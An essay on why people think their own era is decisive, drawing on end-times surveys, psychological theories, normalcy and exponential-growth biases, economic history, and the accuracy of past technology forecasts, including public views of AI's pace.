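The Pew Research Center ran the largest recent survey on the subject, questioning 10,156 Americans in April 2022. Later surveys were smaller and used different wording. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) asked 1,101 adult citizens about the end of the world as the Book of Revelation predicts it. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,409 Americans whether the world would end in their lifetime. Verasight's *Just over half believe the final battle between good and evil is here* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults.

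| Survey | Belief | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2022 | "We are living in the end times" | 39% |
| Pew Research Center, 2022 | Jesus will definitely or probably return in my lifetime | 10% |
| YouGov, 2025 | The end predicted in Revelation will come in my lifetime | 14% |
| Billet and colleagues, 2025 | The world will end in my lifetime | nearly a third |
| Verasight, 2026 | The final battle between good and evil has come, and people need "the full armor of God" | 52% |

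These figures can't show whether the belief is spreading, because the questions differ too much. Verasight's statement contains two claims, and a devout person might agree with it mainly because of the second. Pew asked the same people two questions in the same week, and 39% said they were living in the end times, but only 10% said they expected to see Jesus return. At least about three-quarters of the first group therefore did not say they expected to see him return. Some may have had a secular catastrophe in mind, and others may think of the end times as a period that lasts for centuries.

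"The end of the world" is also vague. Matthew Billet, the psychologist who led the 2025 survey, said in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet by something like a comet.

Few people seem to attach a date to the general belief. About half of YouGov's respondents had heard claims that the Rapture, in which God takes believers up to heaven, would happen on 23 September 2025. Of those, only 10% said they had thought it would or might happen. YouGov asked them two to four days after that date, so some may have been unwilling to admit they had thought so.

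People who say the end is near may not act as if they believe it. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (University of Oxford, 2024) reports that one in seven people worldwide thought the end was near in an Ipsos poll in May 2012, but few seem to have taken out large loans they never expected to repay. The post suggests that some people enjoy such predictions more than they fear them. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and even believers would be unwise to borrow heavily if they were unsure of the date.

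Belief in the end times also varies with religion. In Pew's survey, 76% of Protestants in historically Black churches and 63% of evangelicals said they were living in the end times, compared with 27% of Catholics and 23% of people with no religion. A need that everyone shares can't explain those differences by itself. It might make people receptive to the idea of a final age, but what their church teaches matters a great deal.

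### A story with an ending

In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), the literary critic Frank Kermode gave the best-known account of why people imagine a final age. He pointed out that people are born and die in the middle of history, without seeing how it began or how it turns out. To make sense of their lives, he argued, they imagine a beginning and an end that give the middle a meaning, as a novel's plot does. He also thought the imagined end stands for a person's own death, which would help explain why people so often place it close to their own time.

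Kermode's evidence is mostly a history of failed predictions. When the year 1000 passed without the Last Judgment, some people decided to count from Christ's death instead of his birth, which moved the date to 1033. The Italian abbot Joachim of Flora, who died in 1202, calculated that the last great transition would begin in 1260. Allies and opponents of his followers disagreed about whether the emperor Frederick II was the Beast of Revelation or the saviour who would defeat it. Frederick died in 1250, ten years before the predicted date, but the speculation continued. Kermode concluded that the idea of an apocalypse "can be disconfirmed without being discredited". If people had believed in it only because of the calculations, a failed date should have weakened their belief more.

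He also showed how easy it is to find evidence that an age has ended. Anyone who wants to treat 1900 as a turning point can mention that Nietzsche died that year, Freud published *The Interpretation of Dreams*, and Max Planck announced his quantum hypothesis. Someone looking for a turning point in 1895 or 1905 could probably find similar evidence.

But Kermode chose cases in which people expected the end, and he didn't count the people or periods that did not. His own examples include doubters. The medieval Church discouraged precise predictions, and in 954 a monk named Adso argued that nobody could calculate the date. People can also need an ending without needing it to come soon. A Christian who expects the Last Judgment in ten thousand years already has a complete story. In YouGov's poll, 32% of Americans thought the end predicted in Revelation would come after their lifetime, more than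 twice the 14% who expected to see it.

Kermode called crisis "a way of thinking about one's moment", not a property of the moment itself. He still thought it plainly true that technology was changing faster in the 1960s than ever before, and objected only to the idea that this made the period a break with all earlier history.

### The wish to matter

Living at a decisive moment might also make people feel important. According to significance-quest theory, which the psychologist Arie Kruglanski developed with colleagues, the wish to matter to others is a basic human motive. *Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022) describes how this wish leads to action. A humiliation, a failure or a chance of glory first makes the need urgent. The person then learns from a narrative which actions deserve respect, and a network of people who accept the narrative rewards those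 actions with status.

Several experiments support parts of this account. In one, American students who recalled a humiliation went on to endorse more extreme versions of their own party's values, whether they were Democrats or Republicans. In another, people who wrote about a personal hero then reported a stronger wish to be significant. Outside the laboratory, detained members of a Sri Lankan terrorist organisation who felt less significant were more likely to support violent struggle, though this correlation can't show which came first.

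These studies measured political commitment, support for violence and the wish for significance itself. Extending their findings to beliefs about one's own era is an inference, but a plausible one, because a narrative in which everything depends on the next few years offers a great deal of significance to anyone who joins in. A campaigner who has just suffered a humiliating defeat might find such a narrative especially attractive.

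One difficulty with the theory is that everyone alive shares the same era, so living in an important one does not make a person more important than their neighbours. A special role, such as seeing the danger before others do or working to avert it, could set someone apart. If the theory explains people's claims that their era is special at all, it should therefore explain them better among activists and insiders than among the general public.

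The other difficulty is that the same need can produce the opposite belief. According to Kruglanski and colleagues, people earn significance by living up to whatever their own group values. A person can gain respect by announcing a turning point in a group that admires prophets, or by dismissing one among historians or engineers who pride themselves on not falling for hype.

Freddie deBoer has accused people who expect AI to transform the world of needing to feel important. No study seems to have tested this on people who work on AI or worry about it. A simple survey would not settle the matter, even if it found that AI researchers want to feel important more than other people do. Someone who took a job in AI because they already believed it was important would give the same answers as someone who adopted that belief to make their job feel important.

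A better test would be an experiment in which researchers ask a random half of the participants to recall a humiliation, as in the study of students, and then ask everyone how decisive the present period is. They would also need to ask about a period in which the participants could play no part, such as the 1780s. If recalling a humiliation raised only the rating of the present, that would be direct evidence that the wish to matter can lead people to call their own era decisive. If it raised both ratings, it might just have put the participants in a more dramatic mood.

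### The fear of death

Supporters of terror management theory argue that people manage their fear of death by belonging to something that will last. They might expect to survive literally, as a soul, or symbolically, through their children, their nation or their work. A person who helped to decide the course of history would have a strong claim to symbolic immortality, so the theory could explain why people might want to live at a turning point.

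Psychologists usually test the theory by asking some participants to write about their own death and others about something else. In a well-known American study from 1994, students who had written about death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. By 2010, researchers had published more than 270 such experiments, and the average effect was fairly large.

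The effect has since proved hard to reproduce. In 2022, a project called Many Labs 4 reported trying to repeat the 1994 study in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. It found no effect, even in the laboratories that had used the original researchers' advice. Supporters of the theory objected to how the project chose which samples to include. Still, a large effect should not depend on that choice, and the failure casts doubt on the many similar experiments that smaller teams had already run.

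Even if the theory is right, it does not clearly predict that people will want to believe in a final age, because human extinction would leave no nation or family to live on in. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) examined how people react to predictions of human extinction. In the first two studies, participants who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than those without that belief. But in three further studies, thoughts of symbolic immortality made the soul believers more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end.

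The first result has a simpler explanation, which is that many people who believe in the soul also belong to a religion that teaches that the world will end. The researchers could not assign people a belief in the soul. The later studies are more informative because they changed what participants were thinking about. They suggest that people who hope to be remembered have a reason to reject predictions of extinction, although they might welcome a turning point that led to a long and better future.

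Billet and his colleagues found another reason to doubt that belief in a coming end is just a form of the fear of death. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), their measure of end-of-the-world beliefs proved distinct from death anxiety, general pessimism and fatalism. Kermode could reply that people are often unaware of what they fear, but if so, a questionnaire could hardly test his idea.

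### Does belief in a near end make people give up?

Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan wanted to know whether expecting the end of the world changes how people respond to dangers. They first developed a 25-item scale through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. It measures how near people think the end is, whether they believe humans will cause it, whether they believe God or another supernatural force will, how much personal control they feel they have, and whether they expect the end to be good or bad.

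The main survey, in mid-2025, covered Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Because the researchers built the sample around these groups, the share who expected the world to end in their lifetime may not match the national share. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that each participant read about one randomly chosen type of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including AI). Participants then said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support spending 10% of GDP on the problem, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government to address it.

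People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw greater risk. Those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme action, which makes sense if nobody can prevent a divine plan. However, *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of how people see climate change, describes the findings on end-times belief as mixed and mentions young evangelicals who thought of the apocalypse as a possible renewal.

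Billet's team was puzzled to find that people who thought the end of the world would be a good thing also supported extreme action against global risks, although one might expect them to let the end come. Religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain this result. Perhaps some of them expected a good outcome only if people fought for it. Some people are also drawn to martial law and revolution for reasons that have little to do with preventing a disaster.

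According to StudyFinds, beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were. That is a substantial link for a survey of attitudes, but it doesn't show that believing the end is near makes people afraid. Someone already worried about nuclear war has good reason to think the world may end soon. The researchers assigned the risks at random but could not assign the beliefs that way.

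The effect of age is also hard to interpret. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that end-of-the-world beliefs generally declined with age, except among evangelicals and Muslims. Some decline is expected when the question is about one's own lifetime, because an American aged 25 has, on average, more than four times as many years left as one aged 75. The younger person should therefore be more likely to expect the end in their lifetime, even if both think the chance each year is the same. YouGov's question about Revelation showed a different pattern. Only 8% of adults under 30 expected the end in their lifetime, the same share as among those over 65, compared with 20% of those aged 30 to 44.

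The study barely covers why people adopt these beliefs. Billet told DW that people who expect to play a personal part in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. This is close to what significance-quest theory would predict. But a belief can comfort people who acquired it from their parents or the news, so the comfort does not show that they believe because they want to.

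### Reasons to prefer an ordinary time

Many people find the thought of living in a decisive era unpleasant. When YouGov asked people how thinking about the end of the world made them feel, 9% said more excited than scared, 17% more scared than excited, 22% both equally, and 52% neither. Among adults under 30, 29% were more scared and only 4% more excited. If people believed whatever made them feel better, most of those with strong feelings about the end would have more reason to avoid thinking about it than to expect it.

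Fear does not always lead to denial, since people who expect the world to end soon report more fear of global risks than others do. Whether it does may depend on whether people think they can do anything about the danger. The Billet survey measured people only once, so it would miss anyone who had taken a risk seriously and then stopped thinking about it because it was too upsetting.

Believing that the present is decisive can also have unwelcome consequences, such as having to give up money, change careers or accept policies one dislikes. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific forecast of rising temperatures when the proposed remedy relied on the free market, but only 22% accepted the same forecast when the remedy relied on government regulation. This is better evidence of a motive than most of the studies on the wish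 to live at a turning point, because the experimenters changed the consequences of the belief and then measured the belief.

A turning point can also take significance away from people. Kruglanski and colleagues cite the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who argue that American workers who lost good jobs suffered more from losing dignity and meaning than from losing money. A person whose standing depends on a skill or an institution therefore has a motive to believe that the skill or institution will last. The wish to matter might lead a young activist to expect a revolution and an established expert in the same field to insist that nothing fundamental will change.

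## Do people also fail to notice how unusual their own time is?

People can also mistake an extraordinary time for an ordinary one. Normalcy bias is the tendency to treat an abnormal situation as ordinary and to expect things to go on as before. The term comes from research on disasters, which usually last hours or days, so the bias may not work the same way over decades. But people also adjust their idea of what is normal, misjudge steady growth, and overlook changes that aren't marked by a single event. Any of these tendencies could keep people from noticing a long transformation as they live through it.

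### Floods, fires and warnings

Writers often trace the term "normalcy bias" to Omer and Alon (1994), two Israeli psychologists who helped coordinate the agencies dealing with victims of the 1991 Gulf War. In *The continuity principle*, they used it to mean underestimating how likely or how extensive a disruption will be. They paired it with an "abnormalcy bias", the tendency to underestimate how well victims will cope. The same planner could show both biases, one before a disaster and the other after it.

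Sociologists had described the behaviour much earlier. Thomas Drabek studied 278 families who left their homes before a flood reached Denver in 1965. Many doubted the first warning and tried to confirm it by phoning relatives, turning on the radio or going to look at the river.

People can also be slower to respond when others around them stay calm. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

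Disaster researchers have long objected to treating such delays as denial. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen argued in a 1990 review of research on warnings that people who hear a warning normally look for confirmation before they act. This is often sensible, because leaving home is disruptive and many warnings are not followed by a disaster. Earl Baker's 1991 review of surveys taken after at least twelve American hurricanes supports their argument. Whether people left depended heavily on how exposed their area was and whether officials had told them to go. People who were simply in denial would not have responded so much to either.

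Seeking confirmation can still be dangerous when there is little time. Interviews with 803 survivors of the World Trade Center attacks suggested that people who looked for more information generally took longer to start leaving.

No single percentage can describe how many people show normalcy bias in all disasters, and any figure would depend on whether someone who phones a neighbour before leaving counts as biased. The popular claim of 70 to 80% comes largely from Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, which tells of a passenger who survived the 1977 runway collision in Tenerife because he had paid attention to the emergency exits.

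In the 1960s, the geographer Robert Kates found a slower form of the bias among people living on American flood plains, who tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst they needed to prepare for. *Normalcy bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar mistake by whole societies, which build on flood plains once they have stopped the regular small floods. The error in both cases comes from judging what can happen by too short a record, not from waiting for confirmation.

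### A standard that moves

In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists in his field treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as natural and measures later losses from that level. Stocks have fallen by the time the next generation starts work, so it measures from a lower level. Pauly called this the "shifting baseline syndrome".

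One of Pauly's examples was a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed that bluefin tuna kept getting caught in his nets. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly recalls writing the essay quickly because a journal had a page to fill. The essay proposed an idea without testing it.

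Interviews with 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California later provided some evidence. When asked which species had been depleted, old fishers named five times as many as young fishers did. Some old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. The young fishers could not have seen the early losses, but they could have heard about them from the old, and few seem to have realized how much had been lost.

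People's standard for what is normal can also change within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts containing weather words in each county each week and compared the counts with local temperatures, controlling for rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of Twitter users.

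People commented more on temperatures that were unusual for the place and time of year. But after a county had been unusually cold in the same week for more than about five years in a row, people no longer commented more on the cold. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years. Remarks about unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate was less precise.

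People had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures that still affected them. Moore and colleagues tested whether people had adapted so that the temperatures no longer bothered them, by measuring the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened the mood of these posts after five to ten years of exposure.

The researchers applied this moving standard to a high-emissions climate projection. They found that average temperatures in the United States would rise far above those of 1981–2010 but stay only slightly above what people had come to expect. In about a quarter of years, the weather would seem colder than normal.

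Someone who stops mentioning warm winters on Twitter can still know from the news that the climate is changing. Moore and colleagues also caution that people may not get used to storms, floods and wildfires in the same way. Their result is strongest as evidence about what people notice unaided, which is also the basis for many casual judgments about an era.

### Ten doublings in a month

Growth at a constant percentage rate is hard to judge even when people have all the figures. Suppose 974 people have a disease and the number doubles every three days. In thirty days it doubles ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024, to 997,376.

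| Day | Doublings | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 974 |
| 15 | 5 | 31,168 |
| 24 | 8 | 249,344 |
| 27 | 9 | 498,688 |
| 30 | 10 | 997,376 |

Halfway through the month, the country has only 3% of the cases it will have at the end. Half of the total arrives in the last three days.

In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2021, *Intuition and exponential growth*) asked 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, to answer this problem without a calculator. Half were told that cases doubled every three days, and their median guess was 256,000, roughly the number of cases on day 24. The others were told that cases grew by 26% a day, practically the same rate, and their median guess was 15,000. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases each day would give about 8,600, so that guess was much closer to straight-line growth than to the correct answer.

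Most students knew about the problem, since more than 80% in each group thought the other participants had guessed too low. The error also depends on the speed of growth and on how people learn of it. When cases doubled only every eight days, students who knew the doubling time gave a median answer of 15,000, slightly above the correct answer of about 13,000.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria identified exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, in 1975. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants in the 1975 study gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, illustrate the task with an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so it reaches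 22,026 five years later, which few people find believable.

Timmers and Wagenaar also found that people predicted much better when the same process was shown as a decrease, for example as shrinking land per person instead of growing population. About a quarter of participants then got the predictions right. The largest steps come first in a falling series and last in a rising one.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers increasingly cite it. But there is other evidence for the bias. The Swiss students showed it, and so did the 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, who underestimated growth during the pandemic, when the news was full of rising curves. They came close to the right answers when the graph had a logarithmic scale.

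The bias also affects how people see the recent past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans how many coronavirus cases the country had on each of five days in March 2020. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

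In another of their experiments, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days. Some participants then estimated the total 15 days ahead by working in three-day steps, while others guessed it directly. Those who worked in steps gave final estimates 173% higher and were more willing to support social distancing.

Better understanding may not change what people do. Tranter and Vittert (*Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic*, 2020) surveyed people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States and found that those who understood exponential growth better were no more likely to practise distancing. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerned support for a policy rather than people's own behaviour.

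In daily life, guessing low is often reasonable. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and most other growth levels off eventually. The Swiss students were wrong because the question fixed the growth rate for 30 days. Someone who expects a real trend to slow down may be right, but to expect it soon, they need a reason other than the feeling that the next few doublings are absurd.

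### Changes without a date

People fail to notice some changes because they don't happen on a particular day. In 1965 the sociologists Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that newspapers favour events that begin and end between one edition and the next, such as a battle, over slower changes, such as a fall in child mortality. This would also help to explain why so few Americans named the computer as an important event in the 1980s.

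In 2017 the Gapminder Foundation, a Swedish organisation that promotes the use of statistics, tested whether people knew about one such change. It asked people in 14 countries whether the share of the world's population in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed about the same or almost halved over the previous 20 years. It had almost halved, but only 7% said so, whereas a third would have been right if everyone had guessed at random. Inattention cannot be the whole reason, because people who had noticed nothing should have said that the share had stayed the same, but many thought it had risen. These people probably based their answer on the disasters and wars they had heard about.

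Adam Smith described this problem in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that national progress is often too gradual for people to notice over short periods, and that when one trade or district declines, they suspect the whole country is decaying. He observed that hardly five years went by without some book or pamphlet claiming to prove that England was growing poorer. He advised comparing periods some distance apart to judge progress correctly.

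### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo missed

Smith followed his own advice and saw that England had become much richer since Elizabeth I's reign, but he did not foresee the industrial growth that was coming. He thought that a country could acquire only as much wealth as its soil, climate and position allowed, and that wages and profits would then both be low. James Watt, whom Smith knew from Glasgow, put his improved steam engine into commercial use in the same month that *The Wealth of Nations* came out. Smith's famous example of rising productivity, though, was a pin workshop in which ten men divided the work by hand.

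Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population, if unchecked, doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best rise by the same amount in each such period. He understood exponential growth better than almost anyone of his time, but applied it only to people. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that a growing population would have to farm ever poorer land, which would raise the price of food and reduce profits until investment stopped. He thought better machinery and imported grain could delay this.

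The historian E. A. Wrigley attributes their shared pessimism to the economy they knew. Food, cloth, timber and horse fodder all came from the land, as did most fuel in most countries, so the fixed supply of land seemed to limit everything else. Coal removed much of that limit. None of the three saw that output per person could keep rising for generations while the population multiplied.

How much people should have noticed the Industrial Revolution in Britain depends on how fast the economy was changing, and historians disagree about that. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in the 1960s that British growth accelerated sharply in the late eighteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later revised the figures down to about half a percent or less per person per year until around 1830. At that rate, income per person rises by about 5% in ten years, which a bad harvest could easily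 hide. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in 1992 that national averages conceal how radically some regions and industries had changed.

Wages rose even more slowly. Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages grew by only 12%. Most of the improvement for ordinary workers came after all three economists had died.

Historians also disagree about what the economists knew and meant. Charles Kindleberger argued that Smith was unaware of the industrial revolution, but Samuel Hollander thought Smith understood the technology of his day well. Some scholars read Ricardo's account of falling profits as an argument against tariffs on grain rather than a forecast.

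If the slower estimates are right, it is hard to blame Smith for missing a revolution that had barely begun. The case against Ricardo is stronger, because British industry's use of raw cotton grew more than tenfold between 1780 and 1820. He did notice machinery, and in 1821 he added a chapter on how it could harm workers. But he expected it only to postpone the end of growth, which was a mistake about the future more than about his own time.

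Some of their contemporaries did expect a transformation. Malthus opened his 1798 essay by saying that recent scientific discoveries, the spread of printing and the French Revolution had convinced many able men that they were approaching "a period big with the most important changes". He wrote the essay largely to refute two of these optimists, William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet. Both were right that a great change was near, but Godwin expected it to come from the progress of reason and said little to help anyone foresee factories and railways.

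### Does the public treat AI as ordinary?

Most people do find the pace of AI remarkable, so normalcy bias does not dominate public opinion about it. Among US adults, 64% think AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% think it is developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

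These answers show that people are not generally indifferent to AI, but not how large a change they expect. "Too fast" compares the pace of AI with the pace a person would like. Someone who is just tired of chatbots in every app could choose it, and someone who welcomes AI might not, even if they expect it to remake the economy. The question about survival has a different weakness, because the pollster raised the danger first. Such prompting can greatly affect answers, as it did for the computer in the 1986 experiment on important events.

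The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* says that fewer people now need convincing that AI matters, but opinions still differ widely about how large its effects will be and when they will come. It blames "exponential blindness" for repeated underestimates of AI progress, including by experts. That diagnosis may be right, but opinion polls cannot confirm it unless they ask people for dated predictions about what AI will be able to do, as Schonger and Sele did with case numbers, and then compare the answers with what happened.

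A moving standard could also affect how people see AI. Sam Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He heads OpenAI, so he has an interest in calling its products wonders. But if people get used to software as quickly as they got used to the weather in Moore and colleagues' study, they will compare each new system with those of a few years earlier and see only a modest improvement. They could then say that AI is moving too fast and still forget how much it has improved.

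### How one person can make both errors

People can overrate a sudden event while underrating a slow trend. Climate Central's *How was this winter's cold perceived* (2019) reports that people in 159 of 239 American locations "perceived" more cold weeks than there actually were that winter. The figure appears to come from applying the moving standard of Moore and colleagues to temperature records, not from asking residents. If it is right, people had grown used to milder winters without noticing the warming, and so mistook an ordinary cold week for an unusual one.

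A 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and their colleagues shows both errors more directly. Participants estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They tended to guess too high for dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and murder, and too low for quiet ones, such as diabetes and stroke. Drama doesn't explain all of this pattern, because people who are unsure avoid extreme numbers and so overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. But that caution would only bring estimates closer together, without reversing their order. It can't explain why participants thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about twenty times as many.

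The two errors need not cancel out when people judge a whole era. In a decade with a spectacular attack and little lasting change, people would overrate the attack and have no large trend to miss, so the decade would seem more important than it was. In Britain in 1800, people could hardly miss the war with France, but the economic growth that would eventually change their grandchildren's lives was less than one percent a year, which would have been hard to notice.

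## How often have insiders overrated their own technologies?

The people who build a technology watch its progress far more closely than the public does, so they should be harder to surprise. They also have money and reputations at stake, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Nobody has established how often they do. The best-known checks of old technology forecasts found that between 14% and about 76% were correct, and much of that gap comes from how strictly each team defined a correct forecast. The record shows more clearly that experts have been better at judging whether something would happen than when, and that the worst errors about nuclear power and driverless cars concerned how cheap or widespread they would become.

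### Why a bold promise pays

Developers of a new technology need money, staff and allies before it works, when they have little to offer except a promise. Sociologists who study expectations argue that such promises help to create the future they describe. In the 1990s the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how researchers promise a result, funders pay for the work because of that promise, and the promise then becomes a requirement. Rivals who hear of it may start similar projects to avoid falling behind. A more modest forecast might have been more accurate but might also have left the project unfunded.

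New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) notes that a government office may try to protect its budget by calling a technology promising, and a company may try to attract customers or capital by calling a product nearly ready. Consultants also have services to sell. PwC, which advises companies on technology, predicted that AI would add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, more than China's output in 2018, according to Tim Cross in *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*.

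Some forecasters also have goals other than accuracy. In the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), American experts advising on defence wrote that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. A warning about a possible weapon may be worth having even if nobody builds it, but a record full of such warnings will contain many false alarms.

The people closest to the work are not always the most confident. In a 1990 study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew the figures' weak points, while people committed to the programme but not directly involved in producing them had fewer doubts. An executive's launch date may therefore be much more optimistic than the engineers' private estimate, and newspapers usually report the executive's date.

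A promise may still be true despite this. But if the promoters of good and bad technologies make equally bold promises, outsiders can't use them to tell which technologies are good. They have to look at things that are harder to exaggerate, such as measured performance, prices and paying customers.

### Does the hype cycle exist?

The research firm Gartner claims that expectations of a new technology follow a "hype cycle", in which they soar, collapse, and then recover as the technology comes into use. It calls the high point the "peak of inflated expectations" and the low point the "trough of disillusionment". Since 1995 Gartner has published charts that place current technologies along the cycle, and it suggests that clients use them to decide how early to adopt something new.

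British investors put large sums into railways in the 1840s and lost much of the money in a crash, but the companies used the capital to build a national network. It is unclear how typical the railways are.

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared Gartner's account of tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it with the number of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and proposed a mathematical model that would let the firm measure what it was plotting. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) were still looking for evidence of the hype cycle's "proclaimed capacity" to forecast, although more and more managers and scholars were using it.

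The venture capitalist Michael Mullany took a simpler approach and read through 20 years of hype cycle charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the charts' predictions had held up "not that well". In Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), Mullany observes that some technologies on the 1995 chart became so common that nobody notices them, while others disappeared. Speech recognition had seemed almost ready but took decades longer to mature.

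In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Others, such as cloud computing, became widespread without a crash. Of the technologies that lose support after the initial excitement, six in ten do not recover. If that is right, a promoter who says that disappointment is just a stage on the way to success will be wrong more often than right. But four in ten still recover, so a collapse in enthusiasm is poor evidence that a technology has failed for good.

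Both figures are rough because they rely heavily on Gartner's own judgement of where each technology stood, and because some technologies in the trough may yet recover. Gartner charts technologies that people are already excited about, so its charts can't show how often an important technology arrives without much excitement.

### How old forecasts scored

Forecasts that name a date are a more direct test than changes of mood. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) checked 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" before the end of the twentieth century. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) looked at which features make forecasts more accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti,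 2018) studied 1990s forecasts of what armies would have by 2020.

| Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Eight experts rated the forecast "okay" or better on average | About 45% |
| Technology forecasts from public documents | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| 81 military technologies, predicted in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |

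The two teams used different criteria for a correct forecast to reach their figures of 14% and 76%. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1980 for the year 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1994 and 2006. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020, so a device that appeared 15 years early still counted. They also accepted a system that had passed its tests or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country, even if no army had adopted it.

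Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged the forecasts, and both authors worked at the Army Research Laboratory. People who do long-term research have an interest in finding that long-term forecasts are a good guide to investment. The authors had also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "X may be available if research goes well" to "X will be available", so the score shows how many of the technologies arrived but not whether the forecasters were too confident.

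Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their list, but fewer than half came true. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers whether they meant something weaker and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. They also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one imply an 83% chance of coming true, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list even more likely than that.

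Harsh grading does not seem to explain the low score. The futurist Andy Hines graded the same 100 forecasts and found that 49% had clearly come true and another 25% had come close. He reported that he and his colleagues had scored about 67% on their own forecasts, and that Kurzweil had claimed 78% for his. These were different forecasts, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the higher ones come from people grading their own work.

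The work of Fye and colleagues was part of a much larger project. According to New Space Economy, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents for a 2012 extension, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence. Forecasts that extended measured trends were the most accurate overall. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, but were less accurate about when.

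Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This counts against the view that technologists are always over-optimistic. However, if an event never happens, nobody can calculate how early the forecast was. If the comparison left out such events, it missed the worst cases of optimism.

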